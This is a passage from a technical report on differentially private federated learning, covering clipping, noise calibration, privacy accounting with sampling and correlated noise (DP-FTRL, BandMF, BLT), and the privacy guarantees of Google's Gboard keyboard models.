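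McMahan and colleagues prove this for both ways of dividing, which they call estimators:

$$\tilde f_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sum_k u_k\bar\Delta_k}{qW}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \le \frac{S}{qW};$$

$$\tilde f_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\sum_k u_k\bar\Delta_k}{\max\!\left(qW_{\min},\, \sum_k u_k\right)}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \le \frac{2S}{qW_{\min}}.$$

The first bound holds because Ana can move the numerator by at most $S$ and the denominator is constant. In the second, she can change both the numerator and the denominator. Her update moves the numerator by at most $S$, which shifts the average by at most $S/(qW_{\min})$. Her weight raises the denominator by at most 1, which shrinks everyone else's contribution. Because the average has length at most $S$, this also shifts it by at most $S/(qW_{\min})$. In the worst case, both shifts point the same way and add up.

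The floor $qW_{\min}$ matters in rounds with very few phones. Without it, if only Ana's phone took part, the "average" would be her entire update. The floor must be somewhat below the expected weight for the estimator to give the true average in most rounds, and this raises the noise further. With $W_{\min} = 0.9W$, the noise is 2.2 times that of the fixed version.

Dividing by a constant makes the model take a slightly larger step when more phones than expected take part and a smaller one when fewer do. When McMahan and colleagues compared the two estimators without noise, they found no significant difference in how fast the model learned, so they used the one with the fixed divisor. The operator has to choose the constant in advance, because recalculating $W$ from the exact list of users would make it depend on Ana again.

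The documentation for widely used software does not always explain this. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the open-source federated learning framework Flower, describes choosing clients at random "with a specific probability" and sets the noise to the noise multiplier times $S$, divided by the number of sampled clients. This formula is correct if that number is the same in every round. If each client is sampled independently and the code divides by the number actually sampled, the noise is about half what the add-or-remove guarantee requires.

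### Who does the clipping

In DP-FedAvg, the phone clips its own update. In the version by Geyer and colleagues, the phone sends its full update and the update's length, and the server clips the update. Ana's guarantee is the same either way, as long as her update's length is at most $S$ when it enters the sum.

Ana's protection does not depend on whether other people's phones clip correctly. Suppose Ben has modified his phone to send an update a thousand times too long. What the model reveals about Ana depends on the difference between the sum with her update and the sum without it. Ben's update is in both sums, so it cancels, and the difference is still at most $S$. Sensitivity already allows for any updates the other participants might send, so Ana is as well hidden as before, as long as the server adds the full noise. Ben has spoiled the model and lost his own protection, because the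 noise is far too small to hide an update that long.

This argument works only with the fixed divisor. The proof for the actual number of phones assumes the average is at most $S$ long, and Ben can break that assumption by sending an update so long that the average of 5,000 phones is $1{,}000S$. Ana's arrival then changes the divisor from 5,000 to 5,001, which shifts the average by about $0.2S$. At $z = 1$ the noise in that direction is only about $0.0004S$, so anyone who knows what the others sent can easily tell whether she took part. An operator who divides by the actual number therefore has to make sure every client clips its update.

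A server can clip the updates again if it sees each one, but not if it sees only their sum. This second clipping takes one length calculation per phone, limits the damage from people like Ben, and catches software bugs that would otherwise leave honest users exposed.

### The 2017 language model

McMahan and colleagues tested DP-FedAvg on public Reddit posts, as a stand-in for keyboard text. They kept 763,430 users with 1,600 tokens (roughly, words) each, so every user had a weight of 1. The model had 1.35 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They measured how often its top prediction for the next word was correct.

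Their main configuration had a clip norm of 15, an expected 5,000 users per round and a noise multiplier $z$ of 1. One user can then change the average by at most $15/5{,}000 = 0.003$. Because $z = 1$, the noise on each parameter also has a standard deviation of 0.003. Across 1.35 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $0.003 \times \sqrt{1{,}350{,}000} \approx 3.5$, while the average update has a length of at most 15.

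The table shows the results after 5,000 rounds, with $z = 1$ wherever there is noise. The same calculation gives the lengths of the noise vectors.

| Expected users per round | Clip norm | Noise per parameter | Length of the noise vector, relative to the clip norm | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None | 0 | No guarantee | 17.62% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 16.33% |
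| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.23 | 4.6 | 17.49% |

The model still learns even with 1,250 users, when the noise is almost as large as the largest possible signal. The noise is independent in each round, so it partly cancels over thousands of rounds, while the updates keep pointing in broadly the same direction.

With 5,000 users, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. For comparison, McMahan and colleagues found in a separate experiment that training on public social media posts instead of real keyboard text lowered it by 2.5 points. They also checked whether noise biased the model towards common words, since rare words get fewer updates, and saw little sign of it until there was enough noise to make the model worse overall.

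The main drawback of private training was the extra computation. The ordinary model took 4,120 rounds with 100 users each to reach about 17.5%, and the private one took 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users each, which is about 60 times as many updates. Using more users per round also raises $\varepsilon$ if $z$ stays the same, because each person takes part more often. A larger population lowers $\varepsilon$, which would be 1.2 with 100 million users and the same settings.

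The 17.49% accuracy is an estimate. The full configuration required too much computation, so McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round and the same noise of 0.003 on each parameter. That run had no useful privacy guarantee, but they expected its accuracy to match that of the full configuration. They had tested this shortcut at a noise level of 0.012, where runs with 100 and 1,250 users per round gave almost identical curves.

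Later results at Google support the shortcut. Xu and colleagues trained Gboard models with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54, then with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, which adds the same amount of noise to the average update. On more than three language tasks, the final quality was similar or slightly better with more phones. An operator can therefore find a tolerable noise level in small runs on non-private data, then increase the number of clients and the noise multiplier together until the privacy guarantee is strong enough.

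### Choosing the clip norm

The noise is proportional to the clip norm $S$, so doubling $S$ from 15 to 30 would double the noise per parameter from 0.003 to 0.006, with no gain in privacy. But a clip norm that is too low distorts the average. Suppose nine phones' updates would each raise a parameter by 1 and a tenth phone's would lower it by 20. The true average is $-1.1$, but with a clip norm of 1 it becomes $+0.8$, so the parameter rises when it should fall. Adding more phones in the same proportions would not correct this.

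On the Reddit data, the model trained about equally fast with any clip norm between 10 and 20. McMahan and colleagues also tried clipping each of the model's 11 groups of parameters separately, to $S/\sqrt{11}$ each, which keeps the total within $S$. Lowering the clip norm late in training worked better. After 4,885 rounds, they cut it to 7.9 and reduced the noise in proportion, which improved accuracy while keeping the privacy loss per round the same. Updates tend to get shorter as a model nears its final state, so a clip norm that suited the early rounds later adds noise for no benefit.

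A clip norm that works well for one model can be useless for another. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) measured typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six public federated learning tasks. The length depends on the model, the learning rate and the amount of data on each device. Trying several clip norms on the private data takes a lot of computation, and each trial weakens the privacy guarantee because it uses that data again.

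### Adjusting the clip norm privately

Andrew and colleagues let the clip norm follow the median length of the updates. Each phone sends its clipped update and one extra bit: $b_k = 1$ if the update was already within the current clip norm $C$, and $b_k = 0$ if the phone had to shorten it. The server adds noise to the sum of the bits and divides by the expected number of phones, which gives a noisy fraction $\tilde b$. It then adjusts the clip norm for the next round:

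$$C \leftarrow C\cdot\exp\!\big(-\eta_C(\tilde b - \gamma)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target fraction, 0.5 for the median, and $\eta_C = 0.2$ controls how fast the clip norm changes. If 80% of updates were already within the clip norm, it falls by about 6%. If every phone had to clip, it rises by about 10%. At that rate, a starting value ten times too low takes 23 rounds to correct. Andrew and colleagues recommend starting low, because a clip norm that starts too high adds enough noise to ruin the model before the rule can lower the norm.

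The bits are private information too, and they use up part of the round's privacy budget. Recentring each bit to $-\tfrac12$ or $+\tfrac12$ limits one phone's effect on their sum to $\tfrac12$. If the noise on that sum has standard deviation $\sigma_b$, the bits cost $\rho = 1/(8\sigma_b^2)$. The total for the round should equal the $1/(2z^2)$ of a round without adaptive clipping, so the updates need a slightly larger noise multiplier:

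$$z_\Delta = \left(z^{-2} - (2\sigma_b)^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The recommended $\sigma_b$ is a twentieth of the expected number of clients. With 100 clients and $z = 1$, this gives $z_\Delta = 1.005$, or 0.5% more noise on the model. With Gboard's 6,500 phones and $z = 7$, the increase is below 0.01%.

Clipping to the median did as well as the best fixed clip norm on five of the six tasks, even though Andrew and colleagues chose the fixed norm with hindsight. On the sixth task, predicting tags for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, clipping to the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed norm scored 56.1. Very aggressive clipping worked best on that task, and a fixed norm one step above the best one also did much worse.

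In production, however, Xu and colleagues found that a fixed clip norm worked as well as adaptive clipping or slightly better, and was more robust with large numbers of phones. With adaptive clipping, a German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The researchers still found adaptive clipping useful for choosing a fixed value. On a British English model, its estimate levelled off, so they set the clip norm to 5.

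*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the clip norm without asking clients for extra information in every round. In the first round, each client tests several clip norms on its own data with simulated noise and reports which entry on a public list suits it best. The server adds noise to the counts and starts with the entry that has the highest noisy count. It then lowers the clip norm without asking clients for more information. Whenever the model's loss (its prediction error) on a public validation set falls, the server lowers the clip norm by the same percentage.

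They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters across 1,000 simulated clients. On a two-way sentiment task at $\varepsilon = 4$, their method, DP-LAC, reached 78.1%, against 66.8% for a fixed clip norm and 55.3% for the quantile method. Much of this gap comes from how they accounted for tuning. They assumed that searching for good settings on private data uses three times as much of the privacy budget, so the competing methods had to train with a third of the budget, while DP-LAC kept all of it because it has no such settings to tune. Even when every method had the full budget and the same starting clip norm of 8, DP-LAC reached 84.4% and a fixed clip norm reached 63.9%, so shrinking the clip norm clearly helped on this task. DP-LAC needs public data that resembles the private data. A variant that used the clients' own losses, with noise, reached 73.7% at $\varepsilon =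 4$.

### When the clip norm itself leaks

Geyer and colleagues also clipped updates to their median length, but they calculated the median from the exact lengths in each round and added no noise to it. They acknowledged that this was "strictly speaking, a violation of privacy" but argued that the leak was small.

Suppose the server uses the median update length as the clip norm. Four clients have updates of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 9, and Ana's is the fifth. If hers is shorter than 3, the median is 3, and if it is longer than 5, the median is 5. In between, the median is the length of her update, which partly reflects how much data she has. The median can leak even if the server doesn't publish it, because the noise the server adds is proportional to it. Someone who knows the other updates can subtract them from the new model, measure how widely the remainder varies across a million parameters,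 and get the clip norm almost exactly.

DP is supposed to hold even against such a well-informed attacker. An exact median has no finite $\varepsilon$, because changing one person's data can change the result from always 3 to always 5. The $\varepsilon$ of 8 that Geyer and colleagues report is therefore correct for the noisy sums given the clip norms, but it does not cover the clip norms themselves. Their argument is reasonable for a group of thousands, where the median barely depends on any one client, and weakest for small groups.

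The same shortcut still appears in new work. *Fed-IGTD* (Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues, 2026) sets the clip norm to the median update length from a "non-private probe", three rounds of training without noise. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026), every client clips the contributions of its own examples to their exact median length, then adds noise in proportion to that median. The privacy proof holds only "conditioned on" the median, so it treats a number calculated from private data as if it were public. In both cases the stated $\varepsilon$ does not account for the use of the median. The noisy count of bits could have supplied the median with very little added privacy loss, at least with a hundred clients or more.

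### Accuracy with few clients

The Reddit calculation generalises. If $n$ clients with equal weights take part and the model has $d$ parameters, the noise vector is about $zS\sqrt d/n$ long, while the average update is at most $S$ long. The ratio of noise to the largest possible signal is therefore

$$\frac{z\sqrt d}{n}.$$

For the Reddit model with $z = 1$, it falls below 1 only with more than about 1,160 clients. With 100 clients it is nearly 12, and McMahan and colleagues report that this much noise "destroys accuracy".

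Geyer and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to measure the effect of group size. Each client held 600 images, usually of only two different digits, so none could have learned to recognise all ten alone. They fixed $\varepsilon$ at 8 and stopped training when $\delta$ reached a limit that depended on group size.

| Clients | Limit on $\delta$ | Rounds | Average clients per round | Accuracy |
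|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-3}$ | 11 | 50 | 78% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 54 | 220 | 92% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 412 | 508 | 96% |
| 100, without DP | None | 380 | 100 | 97% |

MNIST has only enough training images for 100 such clients, so the two larger groups reused the same images and had no more variety to learn from. They were more accurate because each client could be hidden among more others, which allowed many more rounds before the privacy budget ran out. The smallest group had the lowest accuracy and also the weakest guarantee, as its $\delta$ was a thousand times that of the largest.

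Geyer and colleagues concluded that several hundred hospitals could train a model together while hiding each hospital's participation, and that even 78% accuracy would be far better than any client could achieve alone. That comparison applies to clients whose data covers only two of the ten digits. A real hospital treats most common conditions and can often train a decent model on its own patients, so a noisy shared model may not help it.

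Recent experiments with very small groups are discouraging. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues simulated five institutions that all took part in each of 15 rounds, and hid each institution's whole contribution. As they increased the noise, macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally, fell from about 0.95 to 0.27 on a radar dataset and from 0.74 to 0.40 on a sonar dataset. Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Further tests showed that the noise caused most of the drop, not the clipping or the equal weighting of clients.

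Their largest noise multiplier was 12, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ by the conversion formula for $\rho$. They describe the sensitivity as $S$ even when a client changes its update arbitrarily, but in that case it is $2S$, which raises $\varepsilon$ to about 3.3.

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), a study of hospital data, did not try to hide whole hospitals. Its explanation, that with five clients in each round protecting a client would give an "unusably large" $\varepsilon$ however much noise one added, is not quite right. Enough noise can bring $\varepsilon$ down to any value, but the model becomes unusable. If the same five hospitals take part in all 50 rounds, $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ requires a noise multiplier of about 4.9. Averaging over five clients divides the noise by five, which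 still leaves noise on each individual parameter about as large as the longest update a hospital may send.

Adaptive clipping does not help a group this small. With five clients, the recommended noise on the count of bits has a standard deviation of 0.25, and at $z = 1$ the count alone would use four times the privacy budget of the whole round. Adding enough noise to fit the budget would leave little information in a count that ranges only from 0 to 5.

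A consortium can instead reduce $d$. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, simulated 96 institutions and tried to hide each one's whole contribution. A network of about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch, did no better than chance. They then froze a model already trained on public data and trained only a final layer of 66 parameters. At $\varepsilon = 0.99$, this kept 85% of the non-private accuracy on images and 81% on text. In their design each institution adds its own noise, so a trusted server could reach the same guarantee with less noise. In one arrangement of the institutions, enlarging the final layer to 258 parameters lowered image accuracy from 79.8% to 75.9%.

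These were simple two-class tasks, and 96 institutions would be a large consortium. If five hospitals trained the same 66-parameter layer for ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 8$, they would need a noise multiplier of about 2.2, and the noise would be three and a half times as long as the largest possible signal. For a group that small, it makes more sense to clip each training example's contribution and add noise inside the hospital, as the mortality benchmark did. Each client in that benchmark had between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of records, so any one record could be hidden among the others.

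## Counting the privacy cost of a whole training run

Training repeats the noisy sum for thousands of rounds, and the published $\varepsilon$ has to cover all of them. For the Reddit model that McMahan and colleagues trained in 2017, the obvious way of counting gives a terrible result. There were 5,000 rounds with an expected 5,000 of the 763,430 users in each, so an average user took part about 33 times. At $z = 1$ each participation has a privacy loss of $\rho = 0.5$. At $\delta = 10^{-9}$ this gives

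$$\rho = 33 \times 0.5 = 16.5, \qquad \varepsilon = 16.5 + 2\sqrt{16.5\,\ln 10^{9}} \approx 53 .$$

The average is 33, but with so many users, chance alone would make somebody take part about 60 times, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 80.

McMahan and colleagues report $\varepsilon = 4.6$ for every user, at the same $\delta$. The difference comes from amplification by sampling, in which the server's random choice of users adds to the privacy the noise provides.

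### Hiding who took part

In each round the server picks each user with probability $q = 0.00655$, or about one in 153. Someone studying the new model therefore has to allow for the likelihood that Ana was not in that round at all. Suppose the model is 20 times as likely to come out as it did with her update as without it. An attacker who knows that this was one of Ana's rounds can use the full factor of 20. For an attacker who doesn't know, the factor is only

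$$(1-q) + q \times 20 \approx 1.12 .$$

Sampling makes the privacy loss from each round much smaller, though the losses still add up over many rounds. For small $q$, the loss per round is roughly proportional to $q^2$, as Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*. The number of rounds Ana takes part in shrinks only in proportion to $q$. Sampling therefore helps most when each round uses a tiny fraction of a large population. For a million users, $z = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, McMahan and colleagues calculate an $\varepsilon$ of 1.39 with 1,000 users per round and 8.49 with 10,000 users per round.

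This calculation holds only if the server draws the participants at random, with the probabilities that the analysis assumes, and the attacker does not know whom the server drew. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) treats the rounds in which a person takes part as a random list. If the list is fixed, the whole run reduces to an ordinary Gaussian mechanism and the benefit of sampling disappears. The same happens if the attacker knows which rounds Ana took part in.

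A network eavesdropper may see when a user's phone connects, and an engineer may find the participants in a server log. If either also has the model from each round, the Reddit run protects an average user with an $\varepsilon$ of 53. The $\varepsilon$ of 4.6 applies only to attackers who cannot tell when the user took part.

### Phones choose when to join

Even the first condition fails on phones. McMahan and Thakurta explain that each phone controls when it connects, based on whether it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and that the number of available phones varies a lot. The server can pick at random from the connected phones, but it cannot give every phone the same chance in every round. If Ana always charges her phone at eleven at night, it is far more likely to be in the rounds that run then. Someone who knows her habits can guess which rounds those are, which weakens the second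 condition too.

In an earlier proposal, random check-ins, each phone randomised when it offered to take part. McMahan and Thakurta say this would have required complex changes to Google's production system, and it still depended on having plenty of phones. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server can either use them all, so the choice is no longer random, or wait for more.

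Google had used DP-FedAvg on phones since 2020 and tested the models for memorisation, but it had no meaningful $\varepsilon$ to publish because the sampling was not uniform.

The same gap between the analysis and the software exists in data centres, where the operator fully controls the data. Programs usually shuffle the training examples and work through them in order, because this is faster than drawing a random sample for every step. In a footnote to *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2023) say that many papers do this and then "incorrectly" calculate $\varepsilon$ as if they had sampled each example independently. They used the same incorrect calculation for their own baseline, to match earlier published results. Anyone who relies on an amplified $\varepsilon$ should therefore check how the code chose its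 participants.

### Adding noise to running sums

Kairouz and colleagues removed the need for random sampling with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). With plain averaging, the model after $t$ rounds is the starting model plus the sum of all the updates so far, so its quality depends mainly on the noise in that sum. If the server draws independent noise for every round, the standard deviation of the total noise grows with $\sqrt t$. DP-FTRL correlates the noise between rounds so that much of it cancels.

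The original version does this with tree aggregation. The server groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and draws one noise vector for each block. To get the running sum after round 7, it adds the noisy totals for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the sum contains three noise vectors instead of seven. After round 8 it can use the single block for rounds 1–8, which has only one noise vector.

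The drawback is that each update now counts several times. An update from round 3 is part of the blocks for round 3, rounds 3–4, rounds 1–4 and rounds 1–8, and the attacker can learn a little from each. For a phone that takes part once in $n$ rounds, Kairouz and colleagues prove that

$$\rho = \frac{\lceil \log_2 (n+1)\rceil}{2z^2},$$

which is four times the loss from a single noisy sum when $n = 8$, and eleven times when $n = 2{,}000$.

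A phone that takes part repeatedly can appear more than once in the same long block. Its updates then add up before the server adds noise, and $\rho$ grows with the square of their total. Gboard's German re-ranking model, for example, trained for 1,170 rounds with $z = 7$ and at most five participations per phone. Xu and colleagues report that a phone's participations were at least 206 rounds apart. The table gives the worst case for Ana's phone.

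| Length of block, in rounds | How her five participations can fall | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, … 128 (eight lengths) | All in different blocks | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| 256 | Two, two and one | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| 512 | Three and two | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 1,024 | All five together | 25 |
| Total | | 87 |

Dividing 87 by $2z^2 = 98$ gives $\rho = 0.89$, the value that Xu and colleagues report. Counting each appearance separately, without the squares, would give 55 instead of 87 and a $\rho$ of only 0.56. Kairouz and colleagues made a similar mistake in their 2021 conference paper, which overlooked that one user can contribute several times to the same block. The mistake affected their results on three image datasets, and they issued a correction.

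Correlating the noise is still worthwhile because it leaves less total noise in the running sum. After round 1,170, the sum contains the noise from four blocks (1,024 + 128 + 16 + 2 rounds), with a total standard deviation of $7S\sqrt4 = 14S$, where $S$ is the clip norm. To get the same $\rho$ for five participations with independent noise, the server would need a noise multiplier of 1.68 in each round. The total standard deviation would then be $1.68S\sqrt{1{,}170} \approx 57S$, about four times as large.

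The table assumes the worst possible timing, so the guarantee holds even if participation isn't random and everyone knows exactly when Ana's phone took part. The operator only has to limit how many times each phone takes part and enforce a minimum number of rounds between those times. Phones can enforce these limits themselves by recording when they last took part.

Kairouz and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with DP-FedAvg amplified by sampling on next-word prediction, using Stack Overflow posts and training for 1,600 rounds with 100 users per round. DP-FTRL was more accurate at large values of $\varepsilon$ but less accurate at small ones. With 400 users per round, it beat the 100-user DP-FedAvg baseline at every $\varepsilon$ they tested. An operator who cannot sample properly can therefore compensate with more computation.

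### Better ways to correlate the noise

Tree aggregation is one of many possible patterns, and a simpler one shows the general principle. Suppose that in every round the server draws fresh noise and subtracts 90% of the noise it drew in the round before. After 1,000 rounds, the running sum contains all of the last draw but only 10% of each of the 999 earlier ones. If each draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the total is

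$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + 999 \times 0.1^2} \approx 3.3\,\sigma,$$

compared with $31.6\,\sigma$ for independent noise.

An attacker who sees every round can undo the subtraction by adding 0.9 times their result for the previous round to each noisy sum. The only noise left is that round's fresh noise, but earlier updates are also carried forward. If Ana takes part once, her update appears at full strength in that round, at 90% in the next, at 81% in the one after, and so on. The squares of these numbers add up to 5.26, so the server must make every draw $\sqrt{5.26} \approx 2.3$ times larger to keep $\rho$ the same. Even with the larger draws, the total noise is about 7.6 units instead of 31.6.

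Matrix factorisation turns this into a general method. Let $X$ be the table of true sums, with one row per round, and let $A$ be the matrix that turns these rows into running sums. It has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The server chooses two matrices with $A = BC$ and releases

$$B(CX + SZ) = A(X + S\,C^{-1}Z),$$

where the entries of $Z$ are independent noise of standard deviation $z$. The right-hand side describes what the server does, which is to add correlated noise $S\,C^{-1}Z$ to the sums. The left-hand side describes what an attacker can recover, $CX$ with independent noise. If $u$ has a one for every round in which Ana takes part and a zero for every other round, and $C$ has no negative entries, then

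$$\rho = \frac{\max_u \lVert Cu\rVert_2^2}{2z^2},$$

with the maximum taken over every pattern of participation that the rules allow. Tree aggregation and independent noise are both special cases.

A computer can search for the matrices that leave the least noise in the running sums at a given $\rho$. Choquette-Choo and colleagues extended this search to training in which people take part more than once. They found that even calculating the maximum can be intractable in general, but is manageable for the matrices they needed. Their method beat sampling with independent noise down to an $\varepsilon$ of about 2, even though the incorrect calculation favoured that baseline.

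Google then used a variant called BandMF (banded matrix factorisation) on phones. It zeroes every entry of $C$ beyond a certain distance from the diagonal, so an update stops carrying forward after a fixed number of rounds. If a phone waits at least that long between participations, its updates never overlap. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that switching one production model from tree aggregation to BandMF lowered $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged.

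But BandMF needs good estimates of the number of rounds and the minimum separation before training starts, and the true separation is known only afterwards. It also uses a lot of memory, because the server has to keep hundreds of past noise vectors. With 400 bands and a model of 6.4 million parameters, these vectors take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

McMahan, Xu and Zhang adapted the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism to avoid both problems. It works like the 90% rule above, but with several running totals of past noise that fade at different speeds. In each round, the server subtracts a weighted mix of these totals from the fresh noise. Four totals are enough in practice, and they take about 100 megabytes for the same model. BLT is also less sensitive to bad estimates and can continue for any number of rounds.

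On Stack Overflow, with each user taking part up to six times, BLT nearly matched BandMF:

| Mechanism | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2$ | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree aggregation (its most accurate form) | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| BandMF, 342 bands | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, three running totals | 23.13% | 24.87% |

In this simulation the researchers knew the separation exactly, which suits BandMF. In a production run for Spanish, they planned for 400 rounds between participations and got about 300.

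Researchers have since improved the combination of correlated noise with sampling. Dong and Ganesh sample at random but exclude anyone who took part in the last few rounds, so that a person's contributions don't overlap. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compared newer matrices and found that BandMF still had the lowest error without amplification, but that others did better with amplification when the privacy requirement was strict. An operator must control the sampling to benefit from these gains, which could include one that trains on its own servers, as Google's newer Gboard system does. The gains don't help when each phone's own schedule determines when it connects.

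### Why noise multipliers are not comparable

A noise multiplier is little use for judging privacy unless the reader also knows the mechanism. So far, this report has defined the multiplier as the standard deviation of the noise divided by the most that one client can change the sum. Papers on correlated noise usually divide by the clip norm alone. This leaves out how often a client takes part and how far each update carries into later rounds, and both affect $\rho$.

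McMahan, Xu and Zhang's figures for production keyboard models show how misleading the comparison can be. The values of $\varepsilon$ are for $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

| Model | Mechanism | Noise multiplier | Minimum separation, maximum participations | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Tree aggregation | 7 | 437 rounds, 5 times | 0.94 | 9.29 | 5.80% |
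| Indonesian | BLT | 7.379 | 447 rounds, 5 times | 0.20 | 3.93 | 5.87% |
| Spanish (Spain) | BandMF | 1.411 | 296 rounds, 4 times | 0.29 | 4.82 | 14.07% |
| Spanish (Spain) | BLT | 7.379 | 300 rounds, 4 times | 0.16 | 3.46 | 13.98% |

The two Indonesian models have almost the same multiplier, but their values of $\rho$ differ by a factor of nearly five. The block count explains the larger value. Under tree aggregation, five participations at least 437 rounds apart can contribute 92 units, so $\rho = 92/98 = 0.94$. Working backwards from the BLT result gives only about 22 units. For Spanish, the BLT multiplier is five times as large as the BandMF one, but $\rho$ falls by less than half.

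Noise multipliers also can't be compared directly between DP-FTRL and methods that add independent noise. In the Stack Overflow experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, amplified DP-FedAvg with a noise multiplier of 0.3 and DP-FTRL with a multiplier of 1.13 both had an $\varepsilon$ of about 18. A fair comparison uses model accuracy and either $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$ at the same $\delta$, with the same privacy unit and definition of neighbouring datasets.

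### The Gboard models of 2023

DP-FTRL made it possible to publish a privacy guarantee for a model trained on people's phones. After the first Spanish model in 2022, Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty Gboard language models with tree aggregation, using 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. The models' $\rho$ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ between 4.49 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

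These are some of the next-word models. The last column shows how much more often users in a live test picked a suggested word than with the model Gboard used before.

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Timer | Minimum separation | Maximum participations | $\rho$ | Suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 48 hours | 54 | 8 | 1.86 | +3.99% (against word counts) |
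| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 48 hours | 212 | 4 | 0.48 | +8.28% (against word counts) |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 144 hours | 526 | 3 | 0.35 | +0.29% (against the private model of 2022) |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 96 hours | 170 | 6 | 1.14 | +0.19% (against a non-private neural network) |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 144 hours | 909 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.18% (against a non-private neural network) |

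The large gains in Portugal and Germany are weak evidence of how much privacy hurts performance, because the older models there were simple tables of word sequences. Comparisons with non-private neural networks are better evidence. The private models did slightly better in India and Brazil, but the US English one did slightly worse, with users picking 0.39% fewer suggestions. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of privacy either, because the private models were first trained on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' text in one experiment.

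The timer on each phone was one of the most useful controls. For Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour timer in 2022 gave a minimum separation of 313 rounds. A 144-hour timer later raised it to 526, and $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. For US English, Google first trained a model with a 48-hour timer for 2,800 rounds, which gave $\rho = 1.31$. A second model had a 144-hour timer and was trained for only 1,360 rounds, so no phone took part more than twice and $\rho$ was 0.25. Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for this second model, but $\rho$ was lower because each phone took part fewer times, with more rounds in between.

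The minimum separation between a phone's turns can be at most the population divided by the number of phones per round, and a longer timer can't raise it past that limit. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds between turns, so a run of 3,000 rounds uses each phone about 20 times. In Portugal the limit was about 127 rounds, and Gboard reached only 54. In Brazil it was more than 2,500, enough to train a model without using any phone twice. People who speak a less common language therefore tend to get a weaker guarantee from the same software.

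Separation affects $\rho$ as well as population size. India had more than twice as many phones as Germany but a worse $\rho$, because its separation of 170 rounds was far below its limit of almost 1,200. Xu and colleagues say that only a few of their models came close to the limit, because training speed varies and the number of available phones is hard to estimate.

Using more phones per round shortens the separation but usually improves privacy. Twice as many phones allow about twice the noise multiplier for the same quality, and doubling the multiplier cuts $\rho$ to a quarter. When McMahan, Xu and Zhang went from 3,000 to 6,000 phones per round in Portugal with BLT, the separation fell from 92 rounds to 49 and the maximum number of participations rose from four to six. But $\rho$ fell from 1.11 to 0.75, partly because the larger run stopped after 320 rounds instead of 430.

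By May 2025, Google had replaced all the remaining non-private federated language models in Gboard. Among the models trained with BLT, the Brazilian Portuguese model had an $\varepsilon$ of 1.23 and the Mexican Spanish model had an $\varepsilon$ of 11.58, again at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

### What a guarantee for "the final model" covers

Google releases only the last model from each run to its users, but the guarantees above cover the models from every round. This is the standard way to calculate $\varepsilon$. It may seem more cautious than necessary, because an attacker would have much less information if nobody outside the server saw the earlier models.

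The privacy loss could be much smaller against someone who sees only the final model. If the updates in the Reddit run did not depend on the current model, as happens when the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is linear, the final model would be the starting model plus the sum of all the updates and noise. Ana's 33 updates could move it by at most $33S$. The noise protecting her would come from all 5,000 rounds, including those she missed, and would have a standard deviation of $S\sqrt{5{,}000} \approx 71S$. That gives $\rho \approx 0.11$ and $\varepsilon \approx 3.1$, compared with an $\varepsilon$ of 53 against someone who sees every round and knows which ones were hers.

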